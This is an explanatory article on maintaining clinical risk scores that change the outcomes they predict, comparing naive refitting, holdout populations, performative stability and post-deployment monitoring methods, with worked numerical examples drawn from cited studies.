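# Updating a deployed risk score that changes the outcomes it predicts: refitting on current data or keeping a holdout population

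## How a risk score in use changes the data it will be retrained on

A risk score is a statistical model that estimates the probability of a bad outcome for a person from facts about them. These facts, such as age, blood pressure, past illnesses and current prescriptions, are the covariates, written $X$. The outcome, written $Y$, is a yes-or-no event, such as a heart attack within ten years or an emergency admission within one. Developers build the score from old records that contain both $X$ and $Y$, by fitting the model that best predicts the outcome from the covariates. Hospitals, lenders, schools, police forces and tax offices use such scores, mostly so that someone can intervene before the outcome happens.

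When doctors act on a risk score, they change the data it will be retrained on. Suppose a doctor sees a high score and treats the patient, and the treatment prevents the predicted outcome. The database then records a patient with high-risk covariates who came to no harm. If the developers retrain the score on such records a few years later without accounting for the effect of treatment, the new version will rate similar patients as fairly low risk, and doctors who trust it may stop treating them.

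QRISK3 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. General practitioners in England calculate it from the patient's record and, if the risk is high enough, offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

ASPRE uses measurements from early pregnancy, including an ultrasound scan, to estimate the chance of pre-eclampsia, a complication involving high blood pressure that endangers both mother and baby. Aspirin lowers that chance, but doctors do not give it to everyone because it carries a slight risk of its own, as *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) notes.

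SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the chance that someone in Scotland will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. General practices receive the scores, and a doctor might review the patient's medicines, arrange support at home, or telephone them more often, which may not appear in any database.

### Why a score needs updating

Drift is change in a population or its risk that the score itself did not cause, such as when populations age, treatments improve, or hospitals change how they measure things. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example from Davis and colleagues, who fitted several models of hospital-acquired kidney injury to 2003 admissions at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested them on each later year's patients up to 2012.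 Over that time the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and every model increasingly overestimated the risk. All of that change was drift, because the team was working from old records and no doctor had acted on the predictions.

The kidney models' calibration got worse, but their discrimination held steady. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about one in ten of the people it gives a 10% risk will go on to have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score ranks people who will have the outcome above people who will not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The kidney models stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout. Calibration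 can worsen without affecting discrimination because some errors, such as halving every probability, leave the order of the patients unchanged.

Calibration usually deteriorates first, which matters a great deal to anyone who acts at a threshold. If a urologist suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10%, a score that overestimates risk will send many men for biopsies they do not need. Van Calster and colleagues report a large loss of calibration in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the score predicted nearly three deaths for every one that happened, although its AUROC had not steadily declined.

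The natural remedy for drift is to refit the model, or train it again on recent records. This would be right if drift were the only thing that had changed since the last version.

### Two risks for the same person

Data collected while a risk score is in use reflect both drift over time and the actions people took in response to the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues separate these two influences by defining two probabilities for people with the same covariates $x$. Baseline risk, $f(x)$, is the probability of the outcome under usual care with no score in use. Risk in use, $g(x)$, is the probability of the outcome while a particular score guides decisions. Both can drift, so strictly each needs a date.

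Usual care can include treatment. Before ASPRE existed, some pregnant women took aspirin because a doctor had noticed something worrying, and baseline risk includes the benefit they got from it. Baseline risk therefore differs from the risk a person would have with no treatment, and model developers do not all agree on which of the two a score should estimate.

A patient's risk in use depends on the scores given to all patients, not only their own. Suppose a clinic has forty extra appointments a week and gives them to the forty patients with the highest scores. Whether a given patient gets one depends on everybody else's score too. This also means that $g$ need not be lower than $f$ for everyone. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) assume that scores mostly redistribute care rather than add to it. Where that is so, high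 scorers gain attention, low scorers lose some, and a low scorer may run a slightly higher risk than before the score was introduced.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues want the new version to estimate $f$, because a doctor deciding whether to do something beyond usual care needs to know what will happen under usual care. But once everyone has a score, the records reflect only $g$.

### The second path from covariates to outcome

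Liley and colleagues explain why with a causal picture. Before deployment there is a single path, from $X$ to $Y$. High blood pressure damages arteries, damaged arteries cause heart attacks, and a model fitted to the records captures that relation, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. (For an outcome that either happens or does not, this expected value is just the probability.) After deployment a second path opens. It runs from $X$ to the score, from the score to a doctor, from the doctor to some intervention, and from the intervention to $Y$. A model fitted to the new records captures both paths together:

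$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\text{score})]$$

The "do" notation comes from causal inference and here means that someone calculated the score and gave it to people who could act on it. The first version therefore estimates $f$ and the refitted version estimates $g$, although the two may use the same covariates and code and have the same name on the screen.

Liley and colleagues illustrate this with influenza. In a population that has never had the vaccine, risk assessments show a serious threat, which justifies widespread vaccination. Some years later the risk looks much lower, and a naive reading of the data suggests that nobody needs the vaccine any more.

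Invented figures make the trap easier to see. Suppose that 10% of older people catch influenza in a winter without vaccination, that the vaccine halves a person's risk, and that officials recommend it to any group whose risk is above 8%. Four in five people take it. The next winter 6% fall ill: 5% of the vaccinated and 10% of the rest. A model fitted to that winter gives older people a risk of 6%, which is under the threshold. The officials drop the recommendation and the risk goes back to 10%. The figure of 6% was perfectly accurate. It described people whom a vaccination campaign had reached, and the officials used it to decide whether to have a campaign. (A third version, fitted after the campaign had stopped, would bring the recommendation back.)

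In the influenza case, the refitted score underestimates risk overall. Refitting can also distort the effect of a single covariate, as in another example from the same paper. A score for emergency admissions correctly shows that a drug raises the risk. Doctors who see the scores take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. The developers then refit in the usual way, with covariates from the start of the period and outcomes from the end, so these patients are recorded as taking the drug and staying out of hospital. The new version therefore underestimates the drug's danger, which gives doctors who use it less reason to stop the drug.

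Adding the old score to the model as a covariate cannot separate the score's effect from everything else when everyone has a score. The old score is a fixed function of $X$, so people with the same covariates always had the same score, and the records include no one with those covariates whose doctor did not see it. Liley and colleagues describe what would have happened to such people without the score as a counterfactual that nobody can observe. Recording the interventions would help, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect that to be impractical in many settings where scores are in use, because the responses vary so much and some leave no record.

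A risk score changes the outcomes it predicts only if someone acts on it. Surgeons can use EuroSCORE II to tell patients their risk from an operation without recommending for or against it. Liley and colleagues accept refitting on current data for a score used this way.

A score in use can change the covariates as well as the outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues note that staff may measure the score's inputs more carefully once it is in use. This is good in itself, but the same recorded value then no longer describes quite the same patient. Patients can also change the inputs. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, imagine a patient who exaggerates their symptoms at discharge because they know that high-risk people get extra follow-up.

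These effects are examples of performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and so change the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-defeating predictions from self-fulfilling ones. A hospital readmission score is self-defeating when it prompts a follow-up visit that prevents the readmission. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates a self-fulfilling prediction with a patient who has severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model puts the patient's chance of survival at 9%. The unit does not offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a chance below 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. Retraining on this death and others like it then makes similar patients look even less likely to survive. Refitting can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it. For scores that prompt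 prevention, such as QRISK3, ASPRE and SPARRA, the main danger is understating the risk.

### The exchange of 2019

Parts of this problem were known before anyone worked out the general case. In 2016, for instance, Cheong-See and colleagues wrote about a "treatment paradox" in obstetric prediction models. But the debate about how to maintain a score already in use began with a 2019 article by Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, "Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...". They argue mainly that the better the model and the interventions work, the faster the model will appear to degrade. A hospital that looks only at predictive accuracy could therefore replace a score whose accuracy fell because it was saving lives.

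Lenert and colleagues doubted that refitting was always the best response. They argued that developers should build the interventions into the model, so that it represents the outcome and the treatment together, and that hospitals should closely monitor how models perform in use.

Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) replied in the same journal within months. They agreed with the diagnosis and the call for surveillance, but did not think that modelling the interventions directly would be enough. Doctors give treatment to the patients who worry them most, so in raw records treated patients often do worse than untreated ones, and a regression that includes treatment as a variable can make a useful drug look harmful. The problem is harder when treatment changes over time in response to readings that earlier treatment has already altered. Sperrin and colleagues warned that standard regression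 fails in that situation and that specialist methods are needed.

They proposed an explicit causal framework in which the model first estimates a patient's "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes, and then the risk under each available treatment, so that a doctor can compare them. Otherwise, they argued, high-risk patients will look low-risk because doctors treated similar patients in the past, and updating a successful model makes this worse. They also objected to updating in occasional batches, since a long time can pass between a model going wrong and anyone acting on it, and suggested models that update continuously.

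Their two-page letter argues for the method but does not test it. The method requires data on who received which treatment and roughly why. Statin prescriptions are recorded, but the few extra phone calls a practice makes in response to a SPARRA score probably are not. Liley and colleagues listed fuller causal modelling as one possible solution, but they also suggested a much cruder one, which was not to calculate scores for some people at all. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues later developed that suggestion into a full method for cases where the interventions are too varied or too poorly recorded to model.

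### What to do with an ageing score

Someone maintaining a score under those conditions has three basic choices. One is to leave the score unchanged. It was fitted to data from before anyone acted on it, so that data doesn't include the score's own effects, but drift continues and its estimates become less accurate, as EuroSCORE's did.

Another approach is naive refitting, which trains the new version on outcomes observed while the old one was guiding decisions, as if the old one had had no effect on them. The data are plentiful and recent, and collecting them doesn't require withholding the score from anyone. But the new version estimates $g$, and doctors will read it as an estimate of $f$.

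Alternatively, the maintainers can refit on a holdout population, a randomly chosen group of people for whom nobody calculates the score. Their doctors treat them as they would have before the score existed, so the score doesn't affect their outcomes, and a model fitted to those outcomes estimates the current $f$. People in the holdout don't get any benefit the score provides, and if there are too few of them, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone else.

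## Deciding which risk the new version should estimate

A refit on current data estimates risk in use, $g$. Whether that counts as a bias depends on what the maintainers wanted to know. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define "performative bias" as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\text{score in use})] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\text{no score})]$$

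which is simply $g(x) - f(x)$. Their definition takes baseline risk as the right answer. A hospital manager who wants to know how many emergency admissions to expect this winter, with the score running, needs $g$, and for that manager the refit has no such bias. The target therefore has to come before the method.

### One patient, three risks

In an invented example, a pregnant woman's chance of pre-eclampsia is 20% without aspirin and 10% with it. Before the score existed, one in five women with her covariates took aspirin because a doctor or midwife was worried about them. If those who took it were otherwise like those who did not, the baseline risk for the whole group was 18%. A score fitted to those records shows 18%, and doctors who see it give aspirin to nine in ten such women. With the score in use, the group's risk is therefore 11%.

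A doctor deciding who needs more than usual care should look at the 18%.

Aspirin would lower her risk from 20% untreated to 10%. It is worthwhile for her if that reduction of ten percentage points outweighs the drug's own slight risk. A doctor who mistook the 18% for her untreated risk would put the reduction at eight points.

The maternity unit needs the 11%. With the score in use, it should plan for 110 cases among every thousand such women.

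### How treatment enters the target

Many published models don't make clear which risk they estimate. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, adapted a guideline for clinical trials to distinguish the risks a model could estimate. Under the guideline, trialists should define how they will count patients who start another treatment during the trial. The same problem arises in prediction when patients start treatment after the prediction but before the outcome.

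They illustrate four strategies with 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis. The outcome is death within ten years and the treatment is a kidney transplant. In the table, $T$ is the time to death, $V$ is the time to transplant and $t$ is the ten-year horizon. The percentages are for a 50-year-old on haemodialysis.

| Strategy | What the model estimates | Formula | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | Death, with or without a transplant | $P(T \le t \mid X)$ | 43% |
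| Composite | Death or transplant, whichever comes first | $P(\min(T,V) \le t \mid X)$ | 95% |
| While untreated | Death before any transplant | $P(T \le t,\ T < V \mid X)$ | 34% |
| Hypothetical | Death if nobody received a transplant | $P(T^{V=\infty} \le t \mid X)$ | 59–62% |

The same patient's risk can be anywhere from 34% to 95%, and none of these figures is a mistake. The 34% is useful to someone on a waiting list. From the 95%, a policy-maker can see that only one such patient in twenty will be alive and without a transplant after ten years. The hypothetical figure is a range because the team estimated it in four ways, each of which requires strong assumptions about why some patients got transplants and others did not.

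The hypothetical strategy gives untreated risk. Baseline risk and risk in use are both "ignore treatment" risks and differ only in whether doctors had a score when they decided whom to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that an "ignore treatment" prediction holds for new patients only if about the same proportion of every subgroup starts treatment as in the development data. A preventive score is usually introduced to change those proportions.

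Developers often choose the target without meaning to. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict time to death on dialysis. For five models, developers stopped following patients at transplant, which implies the hypothetical target, but did not explain what this meant for the predicted risk. For three, they counted deaths after transplant, and for another three, they excluded patients who later received a transplant. For the remaining five, they did not mention how they handled transplants.

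QRISK3 has a similar problem. Its developers excluded people already taking statins but did not account for statins started during follow-up. English guidelines tell doctors to consider a statin for anyone whose score is above 10%. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* explains that this decision requires the risk without treatment, and Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, observe that offering treatment to high scorers implicitly assumes the score is that risk. If statins work, QRISK3 underestimates the untreated risk, even if it is never refitted.

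### Baseline risk or untreated risk

Van Geloven and colleagues conclude that untreated risk is the only one of their four targets that can inform a decision to start treatment. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a well-known model of death from pneumonia. Its developers hoped to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because hospitals had been giving them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

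The same could happen with aspirin. If a hospital's midwives already gave it to nine in ten women like the one above before any score existed, the baseline risk there would be 11%. That figure would be a good guide to whether she needs anything beyond usual care, but a doctor who read it as a reason to stop her aspirin would raise her risk to 20%.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would use baseline risk only to guide action beyond standard practice. This avoids this problem as long as doctors never cut back care because of a low score, which may be hard to guarantee where a score mostly redistributes care. Low scorers then get less care than usual, so baseline risk understates their actual risk.

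"Usual care" can also be hard to define. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* gives the example of the 4C mortality score for hospital patients with Covid-19. Some patients in its development data went to intensive care and others did not, so the score reflects the risk of death under whatever care hospitals were giving at the time.

Untreated risk can be defined only in relation to a specific treatment, such as aspirin, statins or a transplant. The responses to a SPARRA score are too varied to count as one, and a general practice will never see a patient who receives no treatment of any kind. Van Geloven and colleagues allow a mixed target, in which the model estimates risk without one treatment, such as statins, but with usual care otherwise. This is a sensible choice when the decision concerns one treatment and the records show who received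 it. For a score that prompts many kinds of extra attention, baseline risk is easier to define.

Boeken and colleagues prove that baseline risk is the best number to show in one simple case, where some action brings a person's risk to a known level and the doctor takes that action whenever the score is above that level. Showing baseline risk then produces the fewest bad outcomes and, among all the scores that achieve this, the fewest interventions. But in their model nobody takes the action unless the score is above that level, so baseline risk and untreated risk are the same number. The proof is therefore a reason to prefer either of them to risk in use, but it doesn't help in choosing between them.

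Recent clinical work mostly aims to predict risk under specified treatments. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* starts from the view that a model meant to guide treatment should ideally be built on data from untreated patients, although in practice doctors treat people according to their apparent risk and life expectancy. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) argues that a single estimate of untreated risk is not enough, because prevention can involve several drugs as well as diet and exercise, and doctors revisit the decision over time. A useful model therefore has to compare many courses of action at many points in time.

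In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue that an earlier article overstated its case when it concluded that non-causal models "may be futile at best and actively harmful". They say a prediction model is meant to estimate the probability of an outcome from a person's covariates, not to establish whether changing a risk factor would help. This is a fair defence of a score used to pick out patients for a closer look, but it is less convincing for a rule like the 10% threshold for statins, where the score itself prompts the offer of a drug.

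### When naive refitting is the right choice

Refitting on current data is correct for a score that nobody acts on, such as EuroSCORE II when surgeons use it only to inform patients. In their 2024 paper, Van Geloven and colleagues list psychological support and care planning as uses for which a standard prediction model may be enough. But a score's use can change. They note that others have suggested using EuroSCORE to decide whether to operate, and a surgeon who did so would change which patients appear in the next set of records.

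Naive refitting is also right when the user wants risk in use and the pattern of treatment will stay the same. The refit estimates $g(x; \rho_0)$, the risk while doctors see the old score $\rho_0$. If the refitted score $\rho_1$ replaces it, the risk becomes $g(x; \rho_1)$, which equals $g(x; \rho_0)$ only if each kind of patient still gets the same treatment.

In the aspirin example, the refit gives 11%. The maternity unit's planners can use that figure to forecast 110 cases per thousand correctly, as long as doctors continue to see 18%. If doctors see 11% instead, they will prescribe less aspirin and the unit will get more cases than it planned for. A hospital that needs both numbers can keep two models, one refitted on current data for its planners and one that estimates baseline risk for its doctors.

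Treatment can change even if the model and threshold stay the same. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that clinicians may modify what a model recommends, and that patients may not receive the treatment a clinician intended. A hospital could also change $g$ without changing the model, for example by moving the score from a printed list to an on-screen alert.

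Van Geloven and colleagues expect the numerical gap between targets to be smaller when few patients start treatment or the treatment has little effect. The bias from a naive refit may then be too small to justify a burdensome remedy.

### Stable scores and optimal scores

Machine-learning research on performative prediction usually judges a score by its accuracy after deployment. The central quantity, which Fybish and Susnjak set out in their review, is the performative risk:

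$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the score's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of people and outcomes once that score is in use, and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty for prediction errors. (This "risk" is an average error, not a patient's chance of illness.)

A performatively optimal score has the lowest performative risk of all, when each candidate is judged in the world it would create. A performatively stable score $\theta_S$ has a more modest property. It is the best predictor for the world it has already created:

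$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

A risk score is stable if refitting it on data collected while it is in use gives the same score back. A team that refits repeatedly has reached a stable score when the predictions stop changing, though this is not guaranteed to happen. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable score can be far from optimal.

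Suppose that the share of women taking aspirin is always five times the score their doctors see, up to 100%. At a score of 18%, 90% of them take aspirin, as before. The stable score is 13.3%. Two-thirds of the women then take aspirin and 13.3% develop pre-eclampsia, so the score is perfectly calibrated. At a score of 20%, all of them would take aspirin and only 10% would develop pre-eclampsia, half as many as predicted. The average squared error would still be lower, at 0.100 compared with 0.116 for the stable score, because a rarer outcome is easier to predict. A score of 20% is therefore optimal despite its poor calibration. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar objection to stability, using a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. A stable score might settle at 30% and prompt a half-hearted intervention, even if the treatment is very cheap.

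The score that minimises prediction error may not be the best one for patients. For example, an intensive care unit might withhold ECMO from anyone with a poor predicted chance of survival. If the score gave a patient no chance and the patient died because ECMO was withheld, the prediction error would be zero. Minimising a loss function is a sensible aim only if the loss includes harm to patients as well as prediction error.

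Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what survives when a team keeps refitting. In the basic model the expected outcome has one part that does not depend on the deployed score $\rho$ and another proportional to it:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x] = s(x) + \beta \rho(x)$$

Hardt calls the independent part the stable signal. The paper's example is a video site, where $s$ reflects a video's quality and $\beta$ the extra viewing it gets because the site predicted people would watch it. For the pregnant woman, $s$ is her untreated risk of 20% and $\beta$ is −0.5, since each additional point on the score averts half a point of risk. Repeated refitting leads to $s/(1-\beta)$, which is again 13.3%.

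If $\beta$ is the same for everyone, each person's stable score is two-thirds of their untreated risk, so the scores rank people in the right order but understate that risk. Hardt proves that this holds however strong the score's influence is, provided the developers add enough regularisation, a penalty on large predictions that shrinks the probabilities further. A clinic with forty appointments to fill could still use the scores because it needs only the ranking, but a doctor working to a 10% threshold needs accurate probabilities.

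Refitting is sure to preserve the ranking only if the score affects everyone to the same degree. Another woman, whose untreated risk is 15%, cannot take aspirin. Her $\beta$ is zero, so refitting leaves her estimate at 15%, which ranks her above the woman whose untreated risk is higher but whom aspirin would help. Hardt finds that in such cases the stable point, now $s(x)/(1-\beta(x))$, need not rank people in the same order as the signal. Most treatments help some people more than others, so the result for equal effects gives limited reassurance in medicine.

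Hardt also shows how to recover the signal from successive versions of the score, which in the aspirin example would be 18%, 11% and 14.5%. The first change is −7 points and the next is +3.5, so $\beta$ is 3.5 / −7 = −0.5, and $s$ is 11 + 0.5 × 18 = 20%. This gives the exact untreated risk without a holdout population. But the method requires doctors to use a misleading score for an epoch, and the calculation fails if the signal or the response to the score changes in the meantime, as it does under drift, the usual reason for updating a score.

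### Accuracy after deployment or knowing who needs help

Liley and colleagues describe the ultimate purpose of a score as helping a health service minimise expected bad outcomes, $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, while keeping the total cost of intervention below some limit $C$. Accuracy matters only as a means to this. Boeken and colleagues likewise regard an alarm as something people use to make its prediction false, so they see no need for the prediction to match what eventually happens.

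A loss function can include illness and treatment costs, and someone working on performative optimality could then look for the score that gives the best results. In principle, this could work better than showing baseline risk, because the search would account for how doctors actually respond. Miller and colleagues give algorithms for optimising performative risk directly when the loss and the response meet certain conditions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues object on practical grounds. They designed their approach for settings where the performative loss is essentially intractable, and a health service can rarely know how its doctors would react to scores that nobody has tried.

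The optimal score may also be hard to explain honestly. Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Khosrowi's worry that treating a prediction's influence as a benefit may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility. In the aspirin example, the optimal score is 20% for women whose actual risk will be 10%. Their risk without treatment is 20%, so a doctor could explain the score truthfully. If doctors responded to it slightly differently, the optimal figure might match no risk that any patient faces, and a doctor could not truthfully explain what it meant.

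## Telling a changed population from a score that is working

Teams usually update a score because its predictions no longer match what happens to patients. Many teams never check for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Teams that do check can easily misread the results because, as Lenert and colleagues warned, a successful score will seem to have become less accurate.

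In an invented example, a hospital score flags 200 of every 1,000 patients. It predicts a 40% risk for each flagged patient and 5% for everyone else. The table compares these predictions with outcomes before deployment and in two possible futures. In one, doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of their events. In the other, nobody acts on the score, but the population becomes healthier and everyone's risk halves.

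| Patients | Predicted events | Observed before deployment | Observed after: score working | Observed after: healthier population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 flagged | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 800 not flagged | 40 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

The share of flagged patients who have the event, known as the positive predictive value (PPV), falls from 40% to 20% whether the population has become healthier or doctors have prevented half the events. If the population is healthier, baseline risk has halved and the team should refit the score. But if doctors prevented the events, the flagged patients' baseline risk is still 40%, and refitting on these outcomes would wrongly lower the estimate to 20%.

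Here we can tell a changed population from a working score by looking at the unflagged patients, because their events fall only when the population changes. But if the hospital had started giving a new drug to its sickest patients, whether or not anyone had seen their scores, the counts could be 40 and 40, the same as for a working score.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts which ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone to the patients it flags, their blood pressure does not drop, and the model then seems to overestimate risk. Doctors may lose trust in it and stop using it. They also cannot check an individual prediction, because, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out, successful treatment prevents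 the event that would have shown whether the prediction was right.

### How far accuracy can appear to fall

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured how misleading this can be. They took a published hospital model and altered the patient records as if doctors had acted on its alerts, but left its predictions unchanged. Whenever the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they added one with a set probability, the intervention frequency. If that patient had the bad outcome, they erased that outcome with a second probability, the intervention's effectiveness.

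As both probabilities rose towards 1, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, which is much worse than guessing. When doctors prevent nearly every event among high scorers, most of the remaining events happen to low scorers, so the model appears to rank patients backwards. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model finds patients who will have the outcome without flagging too many others, fell from 0.36 to 0.00.

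Ansari and colleagues distinguish four scenarios, in increasing order of difficulty:

- **A.** The hospital introduces a new intervention along with the score, so nobody received it before.
- **B.** The score encourages an existing intervention, and everyone who would have received it anyway still does.
- **C.** As in B, except that some patients who would have received it no longer do.
- **D.** As in C, except that something else, such as a new lab test or a second model, also prompts doctors to intervene.

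They then derive a correction for the usual accuracy measures. Let $A$ mean that the score flagged the patient and $\Delta$ be the change in the overall event rate that the score caused. The PPV the score would have had without its own influence is

$$\text{PPV} = P(Y \mid A) - \frac{\Delta}{P(A)}$$

Nobody can observe $\Delta$ directly. The team calculates it from the share of patients treated before and after deployment, $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$, and the average effect of treatment on those patients' risk, $e_{\text{pre}}$ and $e_{\text{post}}$:

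$$\Delta = e_{\text{post}}\,p_{\text{post}} - e_{\text{pre}}\,p_{\text{pre}}$$

In the example above, suppose all 200 flagged patients now get the treatment, 40 of them would have had it without the score, and it lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points. Then $\Delta$ is −0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.04 = −0.04. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40, or 40%, the same as before deployment. Similar formulas correct the sensitivity (the share of events that the score flags) and the specificity (the share of patients without the event that it doesn't flag).

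The team tested the correction on a million simulated patients treated by a hundred simulated clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios. The simulated score never drifted, so the test showed that the correction can remove a false decline but did not measure how well it would reveal a real one.

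It also requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. Hospital records can provide one only if they contain every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, which no test can confirm. If the hospital in the example estimated the effect at 20 points instead of 25, the corrected PPV would be 36%. Ansari and colleagues show that this error grows with the number of extra treatments per alert, so it should almost disappear for treatments like intensive care beds, where the total cannot rise. But that assumes the unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients stay the same after deployment, and a score that changes who gets a bed may well change them.

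Another assumption is that the score affects decisions only through its alerts, so unflagged patients fare as they would have without it. From this, Ansari and colleagues conclude that the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the event, needs no correction. The assumption fails where a score mostly shifts care from some patients to others.

The calculation in Scenario D takes the unflagged patients' risk from records made before deployment. That risk may have drifted too, which is a problem for a method meant to detect drift. The correction also removes the effect of the new lab test or second model, so it measures the score against care as it was before deployment, whereas today's baseline risk includes whatever doctors now do without the score.

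The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or hospital stay. It also needs a record of who received the intervention, so it would not suit a score like SPARRA.

### Watching only the untreated patients

A simpler method is to monitor only the patients who received no extra treatment, since the score did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. Untreated patients mostly have low scores, so their AUROC is a poor guide to the whole population's. The team instead checks whether untreated patients with a given score still have the outcome as often as they used to. They use a CUSUM chart, a tool from factory quality control that adds up small departures from the expected pattern and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

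The check is valid if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have had the outcome. The second is that, if doctors use unrecorded information to pick out sicker patients, the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Even then, the chart may react slowly. Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who trusted the score enough to treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When risk changed mainly among the highest-risk patients, the alarm came much later than with less trusting doctors, because so few of those patients remained untreated. Ansari and colleagues add that heavy trust in a score also causes the greatest bias in its apparent accuracy.

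An alarm also does not show what caused it. Feng and colleagues trained a model on past surgical records to predict nausea and vomiting after an operation, then ran their chart on records from December 2019 onwards. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-sickness drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The team could not say which of these was responsible. No doctor had acted on this model, but with a deployed score, the score's own effect on outcomes would have been a fourth possible cause.

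Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compared six monitoring procedures with a naive one, using simulated patients at risk of readmission for whom doctors could book a follow-up appointment. The naive procedure used the observed outcomes without adjusting them. It raised an alarm fastest when everyone's risk changed, but partly because the positive predictive value (PPV) had already dropped on deployment. In other simulations it was among the slowest.

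The most sensitive procedure looked for any group of patients whose predictions were too extreme. In the simulation, it worked about as well on ordinary records as on records with randomly assigned appointments, although the ordinary records had no hidden reasons for treatment. Randomising appointments slowed some alarms for changes in risk among patients without a follow-up, because it left fewer of those patients to observe.

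Feng and colleagues expect the observed NPV to be biased upwards, whereas Ansari and colleagues do not expect it to be biased. The two teams are measuring different things. Feng and colleagues want to know how a prediction of risk without follow-up performs for all patients, but they can observe only the patients who went without follow-up, and doctors tend to choose healthier patients for this. Ansari and colleagues count all unflagged patients, treated or not, and ask how they would have fared under the care they would have received without the score.

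Waiting for the outcome adds a further delay. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking how well it predicts survival to day five, as an early warning. But treatment can change five-day survival too, so this check does not help to tell a changed population from a score that is working.

### When accuracy holds up and patients fare worse

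A score can also harm patients without looking any less accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to offer palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

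In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months. Once the fast-growing group no longer receives radiotherapy, its survival falls to 20%. Survival across all patients falls from 50% to 40%, but the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

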